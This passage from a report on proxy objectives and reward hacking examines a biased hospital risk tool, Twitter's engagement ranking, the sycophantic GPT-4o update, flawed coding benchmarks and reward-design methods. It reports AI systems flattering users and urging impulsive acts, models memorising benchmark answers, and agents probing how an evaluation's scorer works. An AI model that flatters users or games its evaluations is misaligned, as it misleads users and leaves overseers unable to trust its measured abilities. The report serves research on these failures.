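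This comparison of the three models is the audit's best evidence about cause. Hospital records alone could show that the tool's scores did not match patients' health, but not why. The three models used the same patients and inputs, so the difference between them must come from the choice of target. The audit did not measure the effect of enrolment on anyone, so it cannot show that the patients left out would have become healthier if the hospital had enrolled them.

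Obermeyer and colleagues took the results to the tool's manufacturer, which found the same bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The manufacturer could keep the rest of its system, so changing the target was fairly easy once someone had noticed the problem. The researchers also offered free help to other organisations with similar tools.

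Later work has used the case to test ways of detecting such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could identify the least biased of the three targets from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that giving a model more inputs can make it worse when its target is flawed. For example, distance from the hospital might help a model predict who will spend less but give no information about who is ill.

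### Engagement in place of what users want

Health costs at least measured something that patients and hospitals both cared about. Social media companies rank posts by engagement, meaning what users are likely to click, share or linger over, and it is less clear how this relates to what users want. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

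For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and asked what they thought of the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these, about twenty tweets each, in random order, saying how each tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

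Earlier studies found that emotional tweets attract more engagement, but this could have been because people choose to follow emotional accounts. In this study, both sets of tweets came from the same person's Twitter at the same moment, so that person's choice of accounts cannot explain the difference.

The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement feed had more of the outcome than the chronological one.

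| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | 0.47 |
| Anger that the reader felt | 0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. A difference of −0.18 would mean that the reader preferred the engagement feed's political tweet about 45% of the time. These effects are modest, although daily Twitter users see many tweets.

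Across all tweets, engagement was therefore a slightly useful proxy for what users said they wanted, but it was misleading for political tweets. A developer who checked only the overall average would have missed this difference.

The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms and keep the ones that bring users back. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This prediction was the only one of the five main ones that failed.

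Milli and colleagues did not record what participants engaged with, so they rely on Twitter's own randomised tests, in which the engagement feed led people to spend more time on the platform. They conclude that the algorithm serves users' revealed preferences (what people do) better than their stated preferences (what people say they want). This is plausible, but the two results don't strictly conflict. Users might have stayed longer because of the non-political tweets while disliking the political ones. A researcher would need both measurements for the same tweets to settle the matter.

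The study also covered only one point in time. Over the years, the algorithm had probably influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted, so the chronological feed wasn't free of its effects. A worse opinion of the other side just after reading a tweet also may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithm did not significantly affect hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

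### Ranking by stated preference

An obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no". They kept the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random.

The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Participants' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

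Whether ranking by stated preference is an improvement depends on the developer's goal. It succeeded if the goal is for users to see what they ask for, but it is another flawed proxy if the goal includes understanding people who vote differently. Research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. Stated preference therefore does not always favour the user's own group, and a developer would have to check each kind of group separately.

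Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side than the other two feeds did. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores. If a user said "yes" to 14 of 20 tweets, for example, the tie-breaking rule would decide which ten of those 14 to show. The researchers chose the rule because they judged hostility to be bad, without asking the users.

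Both re-rankings were exploratory, and nobody used either feed. Each drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The simulation shows which of those tweets would have moved up or down, but not whether people would have been happier with the feed after a month. Platforms also rarely know what users would say about a post, because few users fill in surveys.

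### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can state their preferences by giving any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training had used this feedback. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

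OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the developers choose how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.30 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.50 higher on user feedback:

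- With a weight of 0.5 on user feedback, flattery gains 0.25 and loses 0.30, so the candid reply still wins.
- If the model also remembers the user, its flattery might be more personal and score 0.65 higher on feedback. Without a feedback signal in the reward, this makes no difference.
- With both changes, flattery gains 0.325 and loses 0.30, so the flattering reply wins.

A team that tested the two changes separately would have approved both.

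Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good metrics, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

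The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Because an A/B test is a randomised experiment, this one probably showed that the new model caused users to give better ratings. But OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind, so the ratings were no longer an independent check on its quality.

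The rollback is also fairly good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it cannot show which part, because OpenAI withdrew all the changes together. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings in the laboratory, and their results make that explanation more plausible. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the new signal and compare the two versions, and it reports no such test in its posts.

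OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would give more weight to the testers' sessions, add sycophancy to its checks before release, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early.

### How far to trust the testers

The testers intuitively picked up a fault that the metrics had not shown. They were reasonably well placed to do so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since they had spent a lot of time with earlier models and could see how users received them. But they noticed only that something was odd, not what would go wrong, so a developer who took them seriously would still have had to find out what to fix.

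The GPT-4o update is also a single case, and people know about it because the release failed. How much a company should rely on testers' unease depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which this case can't show. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of them bad, and its testers are uneasy about both bad ones. If they are also uneasy about six of the 18 good ones, blocking every update that worries them would stop six good updates along with the two bad ones. If they are uneasy about only one good update, it would stop just that one along with the two bad ones.

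OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its posts describe the testers' impressions of only this one. Hindsight may also have influenced the account, because a vague remark about tone sounds more like a warning once people know what happened.

The case does support the more limited conclusion that when testers' impressions conflict with a metric, the developer has a reason to look for something the metric leaves out. In April 2025, the developer might have done this by reading the conversations that users had rated highly and asking whether the model should have agreed with those users, which would have taken a few people a few days.

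A company can easily record what it needs to judge its testers better. If the testers write down their verdict on each update before release, and somebody later notes how the update turned out, the company will know within a few years how reliably their unease predicts problems.

### Benchmarks as a definition of "best"

OpenAI says it treats its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is. Public benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems with automatic scoring, are also proxies for usefulness. Developers report benchmark scores with each new model and use them to judge whether a change has helped, so a benchmark can become the working definition of a better model.

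SWE-bench Verified was the leading programming benchmark. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 problems from an older benchmark each reviewed by three engineers, and kept 500 they considered fair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company also used such tasks to judge how dangerous a model might be, because the ability to complete them without help was part of one of its risk levels.

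By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

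| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests that demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests for features the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail the tests by choosing another name.

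The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. Overly strict tests should be most common among such problems. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. A model that failed those and solved all the rest would score 83.6%, so the leading models had little room left to improve by writing better code. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because looking at failures does little to reveal tests that are too lenient.

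Models could still gain points by remembering the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers may include them in training data by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a detail that the problem description did not require but that appeared in the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions.

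Strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, while remembered answers make it look more capable. The first error is more dangerous when the score is used in judging risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Other organisations were also moving to it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track models on the benchmark because the results gave a clearer signal.

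In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

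The 30% estimate lies between these two figures. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the true share would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks. The reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view.

A reader who audited the entire set gives a lower figure in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that counts 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Most of the disagreement seems to be about definitions, because OpenAI also counts solvable tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review put the share at 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, close to the top of the reader's range.

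The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories. An agent can also target the scoring system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents behind a hacking incident seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an evaluation's scorer worked.

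These audits need little statistical inference, because an engineer who writes a correct fix and sees it fail a test has shown that the test is wrong. The audits can't establish how much the faults affected the models. If a developer kept one version of a model over another because it scored two points higher on SWE-bench Verified, the discarded version may have been better at programming, but no published record would show this.

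### What companies choose to publish

Anyone can download the SWE-bench tasks, so a single reader could check OpenAI's figure. The account of the GPT-4o update is harder to check because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence.

OpenAI first explained the update in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The post did not mention the A/B test, the testers' doubts or the decision to go ahead despite those doubts. OpenAI disclosed all of this in a second post on 2 May. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had called the first post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough. Both posts seem honest, but someone who read only the first would have thought the company had no warning.

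Even the second post omits the weights of the reward signals, the results of the A/B test and the number of testers who had doubts. OpenAI's admission that it overruled these testers is easier to believe than most of what companies write about themselves, because it makes the company look worse.

Companies also have more reason to explain failures that the public has already noticed. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, but a slightly milder version might have stayed in use without any post about it. When testers' doubts stop a release, the public usually doesn't hear about it. Published cases therefore can't show how often proxies fail in deployed products, or how often a developer's judgement prevents such failures.

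Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps if a company lets them in. For METR's 2026 report, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited its scope. In the same article, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, says he can't be sure the incident was unprecedented because companies don't have to report such incidents.

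## Methods for choosing and correcting objectives, and tests of them

The health tool's manufacturer changed the tool's target only after outsiders compared its scores with patients' health. A developer can look for such faults earlier by writing down why each aim matters before choosing what to measure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this advice into a procedure that starts from a plain description of a task and ends with a reward function. Its example is driving, and Knox also led the study of driving rewards that allowed far too many crashes.

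### From aims to variables

The designer lists every aim they can think of and asks why each one matters. The answer often points to a more basic aim, and the designer keeps asking until the list of basic aims covers the task. Shi and Knox take this step from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who advised people to settle what they value before looking at their options. The designer then finds something measurable for each basic aim:

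| Aims first listed | Basic aims | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Lower cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Fewer collisions, less passenger discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk (how fast acceleration changes), passenger satisfaction |

Developers can rule out some bad rewards by asking why they want the behaviour they plan to reward. For example, a developer might want a car to avoid traffic because that keeps trips short. A reward for avoiding traffic could send the car on a long detour along empty roads, but a reward for short trips would not.

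The last column still depends on judgement. Peak acceleration is the proxy for collisions, presumably because a crash stops a car suddenly. But a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second loses only about half a metre per second. If that takes a tenth of a second, the deceleration is about 5 m/s². An emergency stop to avoid the pedestrian might reach 8 m/s², so it would score worse on peak acceleration than the collision.

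Shi and Knox assume that some set of variables will capture each basic aim, and suggest redefining the aim if no set does. This advice is risky, because CarCorp's staff did much the same when they redefined a good lead as a credit score above 500.

### When a cause replaces its effect

The list of variables is usually longer than the designer wants, so the second step shortens it. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives each variable a cost. A variable counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the lowest-cost set that covers everything the designer cares about. This should stop the reward from counting one outcome twice, one of the faults Knox's earlier checks tested for.

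The rule can give a dangerous result in the paper's own example. Trip time and collisions affect each other, since hurrying causes crashes and crashes cause delays. The graph cannot contain loops, so Shi and Knox keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and drop the other one. Trip time has no causes in the graph, so the reward has to include it. If the designer draws no other cause of collisions, the algorithm counts them as covered and leaves them out. The reward then depends only on trip time, and a car that optimises it will speed.

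A better graph would include other causes of collisions, such as following too closely. The algorithm would then have to include either collisions themselves or those other causes. But this works only if the designer remembers every cause that the car can influence. If they forget one, the car can change it without losing any reward.

Even a complete graph may not be enough, because the reward is a weighted sum of variables. Suppose speed alone determines both trip time and risk. A 60-kilometre trip at *v* km/h takes 3,600/*v* minutes, and people consider the risk as bad as another *v*²/200 minutes (an invented formula). The best speed is about 71 km/h, but a reward proportional to speed can only favour going as fast or as slowly as possible. Shi and Knox note that a designer can add nonlinear variables, such as *v*². To do that correctly, the designer has to know how risk rises with speed,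 which requires collision data.

A cause can be a good substitute for its effect when the aim is only to predict the effect, but it is safe to use in an objective only if the causal graph is complete and the reward has the right shape.

### Finding the weights

In the third step, a program generates pairs of trips and a designer chooses the one they prefer from each pair. Suppose the designer values saving a minute of travel at somewhere between nothing and $1. The first question might offer a trip that is ten minutes shorter but costs $5 more. If the designer accepts, a minute is worth more than 50 cents to them, and the next question tests 75 cents. Seven questions narrow the range to less than one cent. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables.

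Each question concerns something that the earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as a strength, but it also makes mistakes hard to detect. A designer who values a minute at 30 cents and gets the first question wrong will end up at about 50 cents, with seven consistent answers. A designer who has no settled exchange rate might end up with the same result. Repeating a few questions would reveal both problems with little effort.

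The paper reports no trial with people and no system trained on a reward that the procedure produced. So far, only argument supports the claim that the procedure reduces reward hacking.

### Scoring a reward against a ranking

A designer who already has a reward function can check it against someone's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is one run of the system from start to finish.) A person ranks several runs, the designer works out how the reward function ranks the same runs, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

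coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option has a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, so it earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

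If the designer changes the value of a crash to −90, the gamble averages 0 and ties with staying parked. The coefficient is then 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. At −100, the gamble averages −1 and the two rankings match, so the coefficient is 1.

That perfect score applies only to the four options on the list. If a crash scores −100, a car that crashes on one trip in twenty still averages 4.5, so the reward favours driving even at a crash rate nobody would accept. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that differ widely, and they generated theirs using agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, scores from 12 runs closely matched scores from 1,200, but the task was very small.

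The coefficient also does not change under potential-based reward shaping, which a designer can use to help the learner. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over an endless run, all these additions cancel except −Φ for the starting state, so runs that start in the same state keep their order.

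Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the food-and-water grid world from Booth's experiment. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. Each participant did this without the coefficient, with it, and with both the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings.

| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
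|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Perceived workload | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The paper describes these results as a 41% rise in the success rate and a 1.5-fold fall in workload. Nine of the 11 participants (82%) said a version with the coefficient gave them the most useful information, which the abstract reports as a preference for the coefficient. Without the coefficient, six participants did no better than chance, but three chose correctly every time.

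The researchers produced the "domain expert" ranking in this study from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking a person. They used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so participants who saw the coefficient saw a summary of the right answer. The study shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking much more easily when someone turns it into a number. It did not test whether a real expert could supply a correct ranking, or whether the coefficient helps people write a reward from scratch, which the researchers plan to study next.

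### Treating the written reward as evidence

A system can also allow for mistakes in its reward by treating the reward as evidence of what the designer meant. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the engineer had not considered.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let *w̃* be the weights that the designer wrote and *w* the weights they might have intended. The robot works out the probability of each possible *w*:

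P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*)

Here φ̃ describes how the robot would behave in the designer's environment if it optimised *w̃*, for instance how many squares of grass it would cross. *w* · φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if the designer intended *w*. β expresses how reliable the designer is. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a *w* under which all behaviour looks good gets no advantage.

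Suppose each square costs the robot 1 point, and the intended extra penalty for grass is either 0 or 3, with equal odds (invented figures). In the designer's environment, one route crosses six squares of dirt, and a shorter one crosses four squares, two of them grass. The designer could write a reward that leads to either route and wrote one that leads to the dirt route. With β = 1:

- If the intended penalty is 0, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the chance of writing this reward is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%.
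- If it is 3, they are worth −6 and −10, and the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

The probability that the designer wants the robot to avoid grass therefore rises from 50% to 98/(98 + 12), or about 89%.

The same calculation doesn't change the odds on lava's value, whatever number the designer wrote for it. The designer's environment contained no lava, so every possible value for lava gives the same *w* · φ̃ and the same *Z*(*w*).

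The robot now has to choose between a route of five squares, one of them lava, and a detour of nine safe squares. If the written reward gives lava a value of 0, the routes score −5 and −9, and a robot that follows the reward as written takes the short route through the lava. Suppose lava's possible values are −10, 0 and +10, all equally likely. Their average is also 0, so a robot that maximises the average score takes the short route too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, in which the short route scores −15, so it takes the detour.

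This caution can also make the robot miss a reward. If the unknown square held a pot of gold worth 10, the short route would score 5, but the robot would still take the detour and score −9.

In simulations where 5% of the squares were lava, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked reliably when the robot had a label for each type of terrain, and it also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Those using the method had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of the raw measurements, which is a harder inference.

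The method still depends on the designer's judgement, because comparing worst cases requires somebody to decide which behaviour counts as zero under all the possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options and found that typical behaviour in the designer's environment worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary. The calculation also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the robot's measurements. If none of these comes close to what the designer intended, the method will probably fail.

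Inverse reward design's main assumption about designers is also doubtful. The researchers wrote or generated the rewards themselves, so the test didn't include any human designer's mistakes. In Booth's experiment, 16 of the 30 participants wrote rewards that failed in some of the layouts they had been told about. One of those rewards made the agent drink forever, and inverse reward design would treat it as evidence that the designer wanted an agent that drinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers may make systematic mistakes, and expect robots will need to ask follow-up questions.

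### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect that kind of feedback. Their method keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice. A person judges which run in each pair is better, and the method adjusts the correction to fit those judgements.

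Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the method is designed to favour small ones. Where the written reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method aims to leave both scores unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse run's score.

In the invented highway example, a run in which one car never merges has an average speed of 28.5 metres per second, and a run in which everyone merges has 27. If a preference model like the one used for reward models took these speeds as scores, it would predict that people choose the merging run only 18% of the time. To raise the prediction to 90%, the method could lower the first score to about 24.8 or raise the second to about 30.7. Raising the second score would also reward everything else the reference policy did in that run, including its mistakes.

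Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, COVID and glucose tasks from Pan's experiments, and on a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. After two rounds, it did better than every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, in three of the four tasks. It matched the best alternative in the traffic task. The repaired policies beat the reference policy in all four. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

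The researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking experts, which would have cost too much. A human judge would have found the task hard, since a single run in the glucose simulator has 5,760 steps. Wen's evaluators were often wrong about a long passage when they had three minutes to judge an answer, and human judges could make similar mistakes here. The paper proves that the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once repairs stop changing it, but the proof assumes comparisons without errors.

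A repaired reward can also fail under further optimisation. When the researchers trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards, the traffic and COVID results stayed the same or improved, but the glucose results eventually got worse.

In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed the two. The same policy in the same simulator can therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other, depending on which outcome the researchers consider the real goal.

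### Rewards written by language models

Shi and Knox hope to run their procedure as a conversation with a language model, and mention an unpublished paper by Hatgis-Kessell on designing rewards this way. A language model could help someone who cannot program to write a reward, and might suggest aims the designer forgot. The weights would still have to be chosen, and if the model supplied them, they would rest on its unstated judgement, which is harder to question than the designer's.

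The larger change is probably the number of candidate rewards. Booth's participants tried about four in an hour, and a language model could draft hundreds. Choosing from so many makes it more likely that the winner is overrated, so the designer needs a final test that wasn't used in the search.

A language model may also favour variables that merely sound relevant, which was the weakness of the wording-based score in Guo's experiment.

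### Staying close to a reference policy

The methods so far try to improve the reward. A developer can also accept that it is flawed and limit how far optimisation moves the system. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a rule for how strict the limit should be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, restate the definition behind it. A proxy is *r*-correlated with the true reward if, over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy,

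average of [(proxy − its mean)/its standard deviation] × [(true − its mean)/its standard deviation] = *r*

where *r* is greater than 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition puts no limit on how far the two rewards differ in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

Laidlaw's method maximises

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

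where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved. For each situation and action, it squares the new frequency and divides by the old one, then adds up the results and subtracts 1. Making a rare behaviour common is therefore very expensive. If something that happened 2% of the time starts to happen half the time, it alone contributes 0.5²/0.02 = 12.5.

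### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do well on the worst of them. They show that this amounts to maximising

*r* × *a* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *a*²)

where *a* is how far the average proxy reward has risen, in standard deviations. Subtracting *a*² removes the penalty on changes that only serve to raise the proxy, and leaves it on all other changes. If the true reward really has correlation *r*, the formula also gives a guaranteed minimum for its improvement, in standard deviations. The guarantee covers only policies that do nothing the reference policy never does.

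Both objectives are easy to apply to Gans's model with three outputs, where the proxy and acceptability had a correlation of 0.88 before training:

| Objective | Assumed *r* | Good | Fair | Poor | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 |
| Proxy alone | | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |
| χ² penalty | 0.88 | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.875 |
| χ² penalty | 0.999 | 70.9% | 0% | 29.1% | 0.754 |
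| Worst-case training | 0.88 | 95.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.878 |
| Worst-case training | 0.999 | 95.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.878 |

With the right *r*, both methods do slightly better than the best KL penalty, which reached 0.862. If the developer greatly overestimates *r*, the χ² penalty loses nearly all the benefit of training and the worst-case method loses none. The example is favourable, because the reference policy already produced good outputs half the time and the proxy could go wrong in only one way.

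Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in five simulated tasks. Worst-case training achieved a better worst-case reward, as expected of a method that optimises it, and a similar true reward. They then ran a broader test on the traffic and COVID tasks, scoring the trained policies on 1,000 random reward functions at each level of correlation. Worst-case training had a higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlation levels, but these reward functions also satisfied the method's assumption about correlation.

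They also tested a version for designers who know which features matter but not their weights. It reports which weights would hurt the policy most, and a designer could use this to find what the proxy leaves out. But it lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the designer's list, which in the COVID task was political cost.

Neither method gives a developer a value for *r*. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values for each task and settled on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The choice of *r* for Laidlaw's method had relied on the true reward, which a developer would not have.

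Staying close to a reference policy also limits what the system can gain. If the reference policy never does something, it provides no evidence about it to either method, however good it might be. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the reference policies were often mediocre, and repairing the reward worked better than constraining the policy with the best of Laidlaw's penalties. Repairing the reward requires somebody to judge the runs, so a developer with a good existing system and no reliable judges might still choose the penalty.

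### Using several proxies

Shi and Knox suggest that if a system could exploit one proxy, the designer should add others until the only way to score well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wants. Neth agrees that this can help, but objects that every proxy may omit the same thing if nobody can measure it. The best reply is that an unmeasured feature, such as the beauty of streets, still has some protection if neglecting it lowers at least one of the proxies, such as people's happiness.

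The proxies also need to fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues tested a group of reward models on a language task in which an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. The group improved only slightly on the reference policy. Reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and adding more of them then helps little.

Requiring that no proxy gets worse favours whichever option is already in use. In the invented support example, a company using reply B would have refused to switch to reply A because reopened tickets would rise from 125 to 200, and a company using reply A would have refused to switch to reply B because approvals would fall from 800 to 650.

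### Changing the proxy

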